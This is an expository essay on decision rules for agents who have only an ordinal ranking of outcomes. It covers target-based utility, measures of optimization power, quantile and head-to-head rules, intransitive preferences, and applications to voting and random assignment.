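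This works well when there is a fact about what would be good enough, as when a firm is unsure what its customers require. The designer of the medical system has no such fact to estimate, so asking her how likely "no change" is to be good enough amounts to asking her again for its utility.

The default distribution could give her a target she can observe. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer a similar interpretation, in which the target is what the agent thinks would happen if she opted out of the decision, but they admit that none of their three interpretations seems completely convincing to them. Matching an untreated patient is also a different goal from the designer's. For the slow disease, certain partial recovery would score 0.98 and certain full recovery 1.00, only because untreated patients rarely recover fully.

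The equivalence with expected utility also requires the target to be independent of the action's outcome. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) studies the broader class of rules that rank actions by their probability of doing at least as well as a benchmark, whether or not the benchmark is independent. Without independence, such a rule can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose untreated patients are equally likely to have any of eight outcomes, and a useless treatment leaves each patient's outcome unchanged. It does at least as well as the default 100% of the time. A second treatment, whose results are unrelated to the patient's untreated outcome, is equally likely to yield any of the best seven outcomes. It dominates the useless treatment but does at least as well as the default only 62.5% of the time. A rule with one fixed benchmark still gives each action a single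 number, so it can't produce the cycles that arise when actions are compared directly with one another.

### Targets and incomparable outcomes

When some outcomes are incomparable, the chance that an action's outcome is at least as good as the target differs from the chance that it is not worse. Castagnoli and Li Calzi define an upper index for the first chance and a lower index for the second. The difference between the two is the probability that the outcome and the target are incomparable.

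The patient who can't rank loss of hearing against loss of sight faces default probabilities of 10% for recovery, 20% for loss of hearing, 40% for loss of sight and 30% for death. Her risky treatment gives a 50% chance each of recovery and death, and her cautious treatment gives a 50% chance each of loss of hearing and loss of sight.

| | At least as good as a default draw | Not worse than a default draw |
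|---|---|---|
| Risky treatment | 65% | 65% |
| Cautious treatment | 60% | 90% |

The upper index favours the risky treatment, as the outcome-by-outcome test did, and it would do so for any default distribution.

The upper index can't represent a patient who values recovery at 1, each disability at 0.9 and death at 0. The target would have to be loss of hearing with probability 0.9 and loss of sight with probability 0.9, and these add up to more than 1. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* reports the same limit more generally. A utility function over several attributes can't always be written as a cumulative distribution, or even as a probability of meeting targets, so the paper recommends caution with this interpretation when there is more than one attribute.

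### Armstrong's case against averaging

Armstrong argued in his 2012 post that optimization power has no rule for mixtures of outcomes. He considered an even chance of the best or the fourth best of eight outcomes, which score 3 bits and 1 bit. If optimization power worked like entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty in bits), we would average the two scores and add one bit for not knowing which outcome will occur. The gamble would then score 3 bits, as much as getting the best outcome for certain, which is absurd.

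Averaging without the extra bit gives the gamble 2 bits, the same as getting the second best outcome for certain. To refute this too, Armstrong changes the outcomes' utilities, which originally run from 0 to 7. Raising the best outcome's utility from 7 to ten trillion makes the gamble far better than the second best outcome. Then raising the second best outcome's utility to ten trillion minus one makes that outcome far better than the gamble. The bits stay the same, so their average can't be right in both cases.

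The argument is valid, but it also refutes any rule that ranks the gamble against the second-best outcome by order alone, since both changes keep the order of the outcomes. Armstrong has in effect shown that the two are incomparable under stochastic dominance. One commenter rightly objected that he was mixing preferences with utilities. An agent who knows only her ranking has no basis for calling the gamble far better or far worse.

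Armstrong also tried treating every probabilistic mixture of outcomes as an outcome, with all mixtures equally likely. Getting the best outcome for certain is then a single point among infinitely many mixtures, so it scores infinitely many bits. If scores are averaged, even a 1 in 10^1000 chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would score higher than getting the second-best outcome for certain. Another commenter suggested scoring each mixture directly, by the share of mixtures with at least as high an expected utility. This avoids the problem, but it requires utilities and ranks the mixtures exactly as expected utility does.

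### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel started instead with six formal conditions that a good measure should meet. Their measure takes the default distribution, the action's distribution and a utility function as inputs.

- Continuity: the measure doesn't jump when the inputs change slightly.
- Invariance under scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
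- Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action scores zero if its expected utility equals the default's.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: if chance decides between two actions, the score of the whole is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

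A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't just restate expected utility.

Their Proposition 1 is that the first six conditions lead to expected utility anyway. Convex-linearity makes the measure an average of scores for single outcomes. By strict monotonicity, this average ranks all distributions as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that two sets of numbers that do this can differ only in scale and zero point, so the scores must equal a·u + b for some positive a. The zero condition then fixes b, which leaves

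measure = a · (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default).

Only the unit a remains free. It may depend on the default distribution and the utility function, but not on the action.

The post's example divides by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes. This fails for someone who ranks those outcomes in the opposite order, because the unit turns negative and better actions score lower. Dividing by the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes avoids the problem.

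The conditions also need an exception for an agent who values all outcomes equally, for whom the measure has to be zero. Multiplying any utility function by smaller and smaller positive numbers brings it arbitrarily close to this indifference without changing the measure, so continuity would force the measure to be zero for every agent.

The proposition describes which measures meet the six conditions and doesn't rule them out, although the post's title refers to impossibility. The post calls the proposition only "moderately strong evidence" that none of these measures is interesting, because a cleverly chosen unit might still reveal something new.

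One commenter doubted strict monotonicity. Suppose someone wants to maximize her expected income, and a menial job would pay more than an armed robbery. The commenter asked why getting away with the robbery should take less optimization power. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The objection is about how difficult an outcome is to achieve and the reply is about how desirable it is, and we shouldn't expect a single number to measure both.

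### How average bits fare

Average bits meet both invariance conditions, because they don't depend on the size of utilities, and they are convex-linear by construction. They fail continuity, because an outcome's score jumps when a strict preference becomes a tie. They also fail the zero condition. An action that reproduces the default distribution over eight equally likely outcomes averages 1.09 bits, although it changes nothing. An action scores zero only if it makes the worst outcome certain.

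*Optimisation Measures* gives a counterexample to strict monotonicity with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3, compared with 2 for a gamble with an even chance of the worst or the best. But the gamble has the higher average score, at 0.79 bits compared with 0.58 for the middle outcome.

If the middle outcome were worth 1 instead of 3, the gamble would have the higher expected utility, and bits would give the same ranking. So the counterexample has the same structure as Armstrong's. No measure that uses only the order of outcomes can satisfy strict monotonicity for every utility function. Average percentile also fails, because it ties the two actions at 2/3.

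The two authors also tried to include utilities in the bit score. They measured each outcome's utility from the worst outcome and asked what share of the default's total utility came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. They rejected this measure partly because, they say, adding an imaginary outcome with an enormous negative utility could make the score arbitrarily low.

The score is sensitive to such outcomes, but it doesn't fall to zero. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2. The best accounts for two thirds of the total, so it scores 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 makes the three values almost equal when measured from the new worst outcome. The best then accounts for about a third of the total and scores 1.58 bits. Adding a terrible but impossible outcome therefore brings the new score close to that of Yudkowsky's original ordinal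 measure.

An agent with only a ranking of outcomes could weaken the two conditions that mention expected utility. She could require the default distribution to score zero and an action to score higher than any action it dominates. Average bits meet both requirements if every outcome has nonzero probability under the default and we subtract the default's average. But so does the average of any other score that gives better outcomes strictly higher values, if we subtract its default average too. The conditions therefore either rely on expected utility or don't determine how far apart the outcomes' scores should be.

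### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed a measure that is not convex-linear. It is based on disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes from the default, for better or worse. An action's optimization power is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as high an expected utility. An action that causes a large disturbance therefore scores low if a small one would have been just as good.

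*Optimisation Measures* uses Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of disturbance. For distributions p and q, this is the sum of p(x)·log2(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes, and it is zero only if the two are the same. If there are two outcomes and the default reaches the good one with probability 1/4, an action that raises this to 1/2 scores 0.19 bits. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to restore the default's expected utility.

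The post takes p as the default distribution and q as the new one, which makes the divergence infinite if any outcome possible under the default has zero probability under the new distribution. An action that guarantees the best outcome would therefore score infinitely many bits, even if the default already reached that outcome 99% of the time. Swapping p and q gives 0.014 bits, which is Yudkowsky's score for the outcome.

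In either direction, the measure needs an order over distributions, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't provide a complete one. Suppose the default makes three outcomes equally likely and an action guarantees the middle one. If the outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, the action beats the default's expected utility of 2.33 and scores positive. If they are worth 0, 1 and 4, the ranking is the same, but the action falls short of the default's 1.67 and scores negative.

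We could instead order distributions by stochastic dominance and find the smallest disturbance that produces a distribution at least as good as the action's. If an action guarantees some outcome x, that distribution must never yield anything worse than x. The one closest to the default removes the worse outcomes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. With the divergence in the swapped direction, the disturbance is −log2 of the default probability of doing at least as well as x. This version therefore reproduces Yudkowsky's score for guaranteed outcomes and extends it to gambles without averaging.

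The extension differs from average bits. The gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the fourth best scores 1.40 bits, below the 2 bits for getting the second best for certain. Doing nothing scores zero, as it should. However, the score does not penalize harm. An action with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst scores slightly above zero, because the default reaches the best only 12.5% of the time. The distances between outcomes also depend on the default distribution, as they do when averaging bits or percentiles.

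### Judging an agent over time

An ordering of states also doesn't settle which moment should count when the agent keeps acting and the state keeps changing, a problem that *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* raises. If the process ends, we can judge its last state. Otherwise, someone has to choose a date or a test for when the process has settled down. Averaging the states would require numerical values, which an ordering doesn't provide. Judging by the best state reached favours an agent that peaks once, while judging by the worst favours one that only prevents decline. Requiring that the state never get worse excludes an agent that accepts a temporary setback for a later gain.

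Altair replied that he never combines states over time, because once we know how good the later state is, the earlier ones no longer matter. If an agent values having done something, its memory of doing it is part of the final state.

His reply works for goals about the final state. For other goals, the outcome is the whole history, so the agent has to rank histories. A ranking of states gives only part of that ranking. One history is at least as good as another if its state is at least as good at every moment, which is a Pareto comparison with moments as the criteria. This comparison can't rank the history of a gardener who leaves a bed bare in spring for a better autumn against that of a neighbour whose bed is better in spring but worse in autumn. Histories are then partially ordered, and stochastic dominance can compare agents whose histories are uncertain by the probability of each upper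 set of histories. The post suggests further research into when an ordering of states is enough to rank nearly all histories.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* also considers converting states into bits, using a reference agent to set the default at each moment, and adding up the bits over time. Suppose a room left alone has a 1/2 chance of being tidy after one day, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. A robot that keeps it tidy earns 1, 2 and 3 bits on successive days, although the room is equally tidy each day. The paper points out that comparing agents by such sums amounts to maximizing reward, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the ordinal concept is useful. The point about sums is correct, since adding scores treats them as cardinal, but the doubt is justified only if agents can't be compared without adding scores.

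The post gives an example with two agents. The first reaches either the best or the third-best state, each with probability 0.5. The second reaches the second-best state with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best with probability 0.01. The post claims that a preference ordering alone is not enough to compare them.

| Probability of at least | Best | Second best | Third best | Fourth best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
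| First agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second agent | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The claim is correct for these numbers because the tails cross at the second best state, but the result depends on the probabilities. If the second agent reached the second best state with probability q and the fourth best otherwise, its row would be 0, q, q and 1. The first agent would then dominate whenever q is 0.5 or less, and we could compare the agents without assigning numbers to the states.

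Even at 0.99, a full set of numbers isn't necessary. By summation by parts, the first agent's lead in expected utility is

0.5·(best − second) − 0.49·(second − third) + 0.01·(third − fourth),

where each word stands for the utility of that state. The first agent comes out ahead if the step from second best to best is at least as large as the step from third best to second best. Someone who can make that one comparison can rank the two agents, even if she knows nothing else about the distances between states.

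## Quantile and head-to-head rules

Average rank scores can rank every pair of actions only because a default distribution or a list of outcomes supplies the distances between outcomes that the order alone lacks. Two other rules rank or tie every pair using only the order of the outcomes and the probabilities the two actions give them. The quantile rule compares actions by their outcomes at one fixed position in each distribution, such as the median. The head-to-head rule ranks higher the action that is more likely to give the better outcome when one outcome is drawn independently from each.

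### Judging an action by one position

The quantile rule judges an action by a single outcome. To find it, we line up the action's possible outcomes from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and take the outcome at a chosen position h. This is the outcome x for which the probability of a worse outcome is at most h and the probability of x or a worse outcome is more than h. At h = 0.5, x is the median.

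The designer's first treatment leads to decline (30%) or partial recovery (70%), and her second leads to death (40%) or full recovery (60%).

| Position | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Decline | Death |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Partial recovery | Death |
| 0.4 and above | Partial recovery | Full recovery |

The rule favours the first treatment at positions below 0.4 and the second from 0.4 upwards. Neither treatment stochastically dominates the other, so the rule ranks two treatments that dominance leaves unranked. But the designer has to choose the position, and her ranking of outcomes gives her no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.35.

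Manski proposed the rule in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986), a working paper he published in a journal two years later, and proved that it passes the relabelling test. New numbers in the same order change the label of the outcome at position h but not which outcome is there. He also showed how the position expresses an attitude to risk. He calls one action riskier than another if it has the higher chance of the best results and their tail curves cross once. The second treatment is riskier in this sense. Raising h can move a chooser from the safer action to the riskier one but never the other way.

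Manski studied a companion rule that fixes an outcome instead of a probability and picks the action most likely to exceed that outcome. This is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with a step utility function.

### Dominance as agreement among positions

One action stochastically dominates another exactly when its outcome is at least as good at every position. Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, prove this by contradiction, but the coupling built from a shared random number gives a shorter proof. The shared number picks a position, and each action yields its outcome at that position, so if p dominates q, p's outcome is at least as good at every position. Conversely, if p's outcome is at least as good at every position, then for every outcome xj, p yields xj or better over at least as long a stretch of the scale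 as q does. The lengths of these stretches are the probabilities that p and q yield xj or better, so p dominates q.

For one option to dominate another, it must be at least as good at every position, or equivalently, have at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that respects the ordering. A rule that compares options at a single position therefore never contradicts dominance, but it can rank two options as equal when one dominates the other.

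If six outcomes are numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), a gamble with a 51% chance of outcome 5 and a 49% chance of outcome 1 has a median of 5, so the median rule ranks it above a guaranteed outcome 4. If outcome 1 is death and the others are grades of recovery, following the rule means accepting a 49% risk of death to gain one grade. If the chance of outcome 5 falls to 49%, the gamble's median drops to 1, and it ranks below even a guaranteed outcome 2.

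The median rule also ranks the original gamble equal to getting outcome 5 for certain, although the certain outcome dominates the gamble. A third action, which gives outcome 5 with probability 51% and outcome 6 otherwise, ranks equal to both even though it dominates them. With six outcomes, the rule sorts all possible actions into only six grades.

Manski considered these ties the rule's main weakness and proposed breaking them by comparing further positions in a fixed order. If the list is dense enough to distinguish any two distributions, a dominating action always wins, because it is ahead at the first position where the two differ. The rule still prefers the 51% gamble to outcome 4, because the first position decides that comparison before any tie-breaking.

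### Axioms for quantiles

Manski offered no axioms for the rule. *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers, 2009) gave three conditions. Among rules that assign every distribution a value on the same scale as the outcomes, only quantiles meet all three.

- Ordinal covariance: relabelling the outcomes relabels the value in the same way.
- Monotonicity: a dominating distribution never gets a lower value.
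- Upper semicontinuity: a technical condition on how the value may jump, which settles what happens when h falls exactly between two outcomes.

To see why these lead to quantiles, suppose a rule gives an action a value that isn't one of its possible outcomes. We could relabel the scale to move this value while leaving the action's outcomes fixed. The action would be unchanged, yet covariance would require its value to change. So the value must be one of the action's possible outcomes.

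For a gamble between two outcomes, monotonicity then implies that the value is the better outcome when its probability is above some threshold and the worse one otherwise. By covariance, the threshold is the same for every pair of outcomes, and it fixes h. An action with more outcomes lies between two such gambles. We get the lower gamble by replacing every outcome better than the one at position h with the outcome at h, and every worse outcome with the worst one. We get the upper gamble by replacing every outcome worse than the one at h with the outcome at h, and every better outcome with the best one. Both gambles have the outcome at h as their value, so the action does too.

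Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *One axiom to rule them all*, show that a slightly stronger form of covariance is enough without the other two conditions. This form also covers relabellings that merge outcomes, so a rule must still give matching values when we combine neighbouring grades. Chambers's *Quantiles and Medians* uses a symmetry condition to single out a generalized median. The condition requires that if we turn the scale upside down, the value turns with it. This would suit someone who wants to treat good and bad extremes alike, but a doctor who worries more about death than about missing a full recovery has no reason to accept it.

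Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, starts from choices instead of distributions. She gives five axioms under which a person acts as if she had probabilities and compared actions by their outcomes at one fixed quantile. The central axiom requires every action to have a pivotal event. Changing the outcomes outside that event doesn't affect the person's choices, as long as outcomes better than the pivotal one stay better and worse ones stay worse. At quantile 0, the person chooses the action with the best worst case, and at quantile 1, the action with the best best case. Between these extremes, a higher quantile means more tolerance for downside risk.

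A quantile maximizer's probabilities are hard to infer from her bets. Someone who uses the median treats a bet with a 60% chance of winning as a sure win and one with a 40% chance as a sure loss. Asking which of two such bets she prefers therefore reveals only which events she thinks are more likely than not. Rostek found another way to recover the probabilities and showed that choices determine them uniquely unless the quantile is 0 or 1. Rostek recommends the rule for outcomes that can be ranked but have no measurable distance between them, such as letter grades, and warns against using it where the spread of outcomes matters.

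### Votes and assignments by quantile

Caragiannis and colleagues apply the rule to voters who must judge lotteries over candidates. Allan Gibbard proved that, under stochastic dominance, the only kind of voting rule that is efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie is a random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and elects her favourite. Caragiannis and colleagues ask what becomes possible if each voter instead compares lotteries at a single position. For three candidates, the answer depends on which positions the voters use.

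| Voters' positions | Efficient rules that reward honesty |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Only a fixed dictator |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Some rule without a dictator, if there are more than two voters |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | A coin toss between the two candidates with the most first places |
| 2/3 and above | Each candidate with probability 1/3 |

In the bottom row, every voter has a 1/3 chance of getting her favourite and a 2/3 chance of getting something worse. Because 2/3 doesn't exceed her position, she judges the lottery as if it guaranteed her favourite, so she sees nothing to gain by lying. The theorem is correct, but it removes the conflict by assuming that voters ignore a 2/3 chance of getting something worse.

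Positions below 1/3 have the opposite effect. In any lottery over three candidates, one of them has a probability of at least 1/3, so every voter considers electing that candidate outright at least as good as the lottery. Randomization is therefore useless, and the theorems about deterministic voting apply again.

The method is attractive because it uses ordinal information, but the planner also has to know the voters' positions, which rankings alone don't supply. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no lottery is efficient for every combination of positions unless all voters have the same favourite. They also find a mechanism for assigning objects to agents. It is efficient, rewards honesty and leaves nobody envious, provided that no two agents use the same position.

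### Which action wins more often

The head-to-head rule does not require choosing a quantile. It ranks p at least as high as q if, when one outcome is drawn independently from each, the draw from p is at least as likely to be better as it is to be worse. The designer's second treatment does better than her first whenever it brings full recovery, which happens 60% of the time, so the rule ranks it higher. Like the median, the rule also ranks the 51% chance of outcome 5 above outcome 4 for certain.

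Unlike the median, the head-to-head rule always prefers a dominating action to the one it dominates. Getting outcome 5 for certain beats the 51% gamble 49% of the time and never loses to it. To prove that the rule respects dominance, score each outcome by the probability that q gives something worse minus the probability that q gives something better. The average score of p is then its chance of beating q minus its chance of losing to q. The average score of q is zero, because if we draw twice independently from q, each draw is equally likely to be the better one. Better outcomes never score lower, so if p dominates q, the average score of p can't be below zero. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong note in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* that if p strictly dominates q, it is more likely to beat q than to lose to it.

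They also suggest a motive for the rule. If someone regrets a choice whenever the other option would have had a better outcome, the rule picks the action she is less likely to regret.

### Skew-symmetric utility

The economist and decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a general theory in 1982 that includes both this rule and expected utility. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, which measures the advantage of getting x when the alternative would have given y. The advantage of y over x is the same number with the opposite sign, which makes φ skew-symmetric. For two actions,

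φ(p, q) = the sum of p(x)·q(y)·φ(x, y) over all pairs of outcomes x and y,

and p ranks above q if the sum is positive.

Expected utility sets φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so advantages add up along the ranking. Full recovery's advantage over death is its advantage over decline plus decline's advantage over death. The head-to-head rule instead sets φ(x, y) to 1 if x is better than y, −1 if x is worse and 0 if they tie. Full recovery then has the same advantage of 1 over death, decline and partial recovery.

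Aziz and colleagues call this function canonical because it gives all comparisons the same intensity. Equal intensity is an assumption about the size of advantages, even though the rule passes the relabelling test. It treats escaping death as worth exactly as much as improving from partial to full recovery, which a ranking alone doesn't establish.

We could avoid the assumption by accepting only comparisons that hold under every skew-symmetric utility that fits the ranking. Aziz and colleagues report Fishburn's condition for this, which is that p(x)·q(y) must be at least p(y)·q(x) whenever x is better than y. This is the likelihood-ratio order. So someone who relies on the ordering alone, and allows for choosers who depart from expected utility in this way, ranks far fewer pairs than stochastic dominance does.

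### A cycle of three actions

The head-to-head rule can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Suppose there are nine outcomes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each action has three equally likely outcomes: 2, 4 or 9 for X, 1, 6 or 8 for Y, and 3, 5 or 7 for Z. Each comparison has nine equally likely pairs of draws, and the higher-ranked action has the better outcome in five of them.

- X beats Y in five pairs, because 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three of Y's outcomes.
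- Y beats Z in five pairs, because 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three of Z's outcomes.
- Z beats X in five pairs, because 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4.

Each action beats the next with probability 5/9. The median ranks Y first, Z second and X third, while all three have an average rank of 5.

In the proof that the rule respects dominance, each outcome's score depended on q. The rule therefore scores X against Y in one comparison and against Z in another, so it has no common measure of how good X is. Comparing each action with a fixed default can't produce a cycle, because the rule then scores every action against the same alternative.

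Cycles need at least four outcomes, and the winning probabilities in a cycle can't all be high. The statistician Richard Savage proved that in a cycle of three, the smallest winning probability is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%.

Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study a chooser who compares two actions by drawing one outcome from each and preferring the action with the better draw, without working out these probabilities. She makes fresh draws for every pair. If three actions share no possible outcomes, her comparisons form a cycle with probability at most 8/27 (about 30%). A cycle in one particular direction has probability at most 1/4.

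For X, Y and Z, the chance is (5/9)³ + (4/9)³, or about 26%. The maximum occurs with five outcomes and three actions. The first action always gives the middle outcome. The second gives the best outcome with probability 1/3 and the second worst otherwise. The third gives the second best outcome with probability 2/3 and the worst otherwise.

These bounds concern choosers who sample, so they don't measure how often the head-to-head rule itself produces cycles. The rule always produces one for X, Y and Z. Rubinstein and Segal also show that a sampler who compares many similar actions is almost certain to encounter a cycle among them.

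### What the rule achieves for groups

Some impossibility theorems in voting no longer hold if voters compare lotteries head to head. Arrow's theorem rules out any reasonable way to combine individual rankings into a collective one if the collective ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Brandt and colleagues cite a proof that head-to-head preferences avoid this impossibility, and that they are the only ones that do within a broad class of preferences over lotteries. The method that works is to choose a maximal lottery, which no other lottery would beat in an expected majority vote. This method also avoids the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting.

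Head-to-head comparison makes efficiency more demanding because it ranks more pairs of lotteries. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. A random dictatorship elects each candidate with probability 1/3. This lottery is efficient under stochastic dominance, but under the head-to-head rule, electing a outright is better. The first voter gets her favourite, and the other two are indifferent because a random candidate is as likely to be better than a as worse.

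The second and third voters may in fact lose something, depending on how much they value their favourites. The rule gives the step up from a exactly the same weight for each of them as the step down.

Brandt and colleagues prove that when voters compare lotteries head to head and there are four or more candidates, no efficient voting rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can prevent voters from gaining by lying. Random dictatorship prevents this but is inefficient. Maximal lotteries are efficient, but voters can sometimes gain by lying.

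The probabilistic serial rule for sharing objects is ordinally efficient, but it too fails the stricter standard. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) gives an example in which three agents rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d and a fourth agent ranks them b, a, c, d.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1–3, probabilistic serial rule | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
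| Agents 1–3, alternative | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 5/24 |
| Agent 4, probabilistic serial rule | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 4, alternative | 0 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

All four prefer the alternative head to head. For each of the first three, it gives the better object 36.8% of the time and the worse one 36.5%. This lead is tiny, but in simulations reported by Becker and colleagues, the probabilistic serial rule failed in this way for more than a quarter of random sets of rankings with four agents and more than 90% with seven.

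Their remedy is a market with artificial money, adapted from a 1979 proposal by Hylland and Zeckhauser. Every agent gets the same budget and buys the probabilities she likes best at common prices, choosing the cheapest if several are equally good. Prices adjust until all the probability is sold. Nobody envies anyone else, because each could have afforded the others' lotteries. Becker and colleagues prove that such prices exist even when preferences over lotteries contain cycles, and that the result is efficient head to head as long as each agent's ranking of the objects themselves is transitive. Like Hylland and Zeckhauser's original, the market doesn't guarantee that agents report their preferences honestly.

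In one example, agent 1 ranks three objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Each agent has a budget of 1/3, and the prices are 2/3 for a, 1/3 for b and 0 for c. Agents 1 and 2 each buy half of a and take half of c for free, and agent 3 buys b.

By the head-to-head rule, agent 1 doesn't envy agent 3, because her own lottery is equally likely to give her something better or worse than b. But if she values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, her lottery is worth 0.5 to her and agent 3's is worth 0.9, so her ranking is compatible with strong envy. The probabilistic serial rule prevents such envy for every utility function that fits the rankings. The market therefore gains efficiency under the head-to-head rule but loses a guarantee that didn't depend on that rule.

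### Defending intransitive preferences

Critics of cycles usually object that someone facing X, Y and Z can't choose, because whichever she picks, she prefers another. A trader could also charge her a small fee for each swap around the cycle and repeat this indefinitely.

Defenders reply that she can choose a lottery over the actions. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery is unbeaten under any skew-symmetric utility. In the example, she can pick X, Y or Z with probability 1/3 each. This lottery ties with all three, since each beats one of the others by as much as it loses to the third. Aziz and colleagues say the main appeal of transitivity is arguably that it guarantees a best choice, so they think little is lost without transitivity.

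However, the mixture is best only until she learns its result. If the draw gives her X, she would rather have Z, and the cycle starts again. She can avoid this by committing to the draw, but then she has to stick to an action that her own rule ranks below another available one.

Fishburn went further and questioned the requirement itself. Becker and colleagues quote him as saying he had "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory". They also cite evidence that people's choices systematically violate standard axioms, though this is more relevant to how people choose than to how they should choose.

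Regret provides a better defence of the cycle. If a person's outcomes include what they turned down, then choosing X over Y is a different outcome from choosing X over Z, and the cycle is consistent. But the designer can't use this defence, because her ranking doesn't take into account what another treatment would have done.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out

The trouble with both rules has a common source. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of uncertain actions must maximize expected utility if it meets four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to actions instead of outcomes. The other two are:

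- Independence: p is better than q exactly when a mixture of p with some third action is better than the same mixture of q with that action.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

A rule that meets all four therefore contains a cardinal utility, even if its user didn't supply one. Averaging equally spaced ranks meets them and passes the relabelling test, but its results depend on which outcomes are listed, including those that neither action can produce. The quantile and head-to-head rules avoid this because they use only the order of the outcomes that the two actions can produce.

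If there are four or more grades of outcome, no rule that uses only their order can meet all four axioms and also rank a better outcome above a worse one when both are certain. Let w, x, y and z be outcomes from worst to best, with utilities of 0 for w and 1 for z. By continuity, some gamble between w and z is exactly as good as x for certain. Call its probability of z the break-even chance m, so x has utility m. If y replaces x, there is still one outcome between w and z, so the break-even chance must stay the same. Then y also has utility m, and the rule ranks it no higher than x even though y is better. For both the median and the head-to-head rule, the break-even chance is 1/2 for any three outcomes, so no single utility function fits either rule.

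Stochastic dominance escapes the contradiction by giving up completeness. A complete rule has to give up something else.

| | Transitivity | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile rule | Yes | No | No |
| Head-to-head rule | Not with four or more outcomes | No | Yes |
| Worst outcome first | Yes | Yes | No |

The median rule violates independence. Suppose a treatment cures 60% of patients and kills 40%, while doing nothing leaves everyone unchanged. The median result is "healthy" with treatment and "unchanged" without it, so the rule recommends treatment. Now suppose that 40% of patients will die before either choice can affect them. Treatment then leaves 36% healthy and 64% dead, while doing nothing leaves 60% unchanged and 40% dead. The medians are now "dead" and "unchanged", so the rule recommends doing nothing. The recommendation reverses even though the treatment works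 as well as before for everyone it can affect, and the other patients die under either choice.

The median fails continuity because a tiny change in probability can move it from one outcome to another. With an even chance of death or health, either outcome could count as the median. If we choose the better one, the gamble is as good as certain health, but any extra chance of death, however small, makes it as bad as certain death. If we choose the worse one, the jump occurs when we add any extra chance of health.

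The head-to-head rule violates independence even with three outcomes, where it can't produce cycles. Suppose a treatment cures 45% of patients and kills 55%. The rule recommends doing nothing, which gives the better result 55% of the time. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the patient recovers without help, and the choice matters only if she doesn't. Treatment then gives her a 72.5% chance of health and a 27.5% chance of death, while doing nothing gives her a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of no change. The rule now recommends treatment, because it gives the better result 36.25% of the time and the worse one 27.5%.

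This reversal occurs because the rule draws the two actions' outcomes independently, as if the coin could land differently depending on the choice. If we used the same toss for both, the actions would tie whenever the patient recovered unaided, and doing nothing would win more often in the remaining cases.

A complete rule can also keep both transitivity and independence. One such rule ranks actions by their probability of the worst outcome, with lower probabilities ranked higher. If these are equal, it compares the probabilities of the next worst outcome, and so on. This rule uses only the order of the outcomes, respects dominance and ties two actions only if they give every outcome the same probability. It gives up only continuity, but the designer would have to accept an extreme attitude to risk. If doing nothing killed nobody, she would have to refuse a treatment that cured all but one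 patient in a billion and killed that one.
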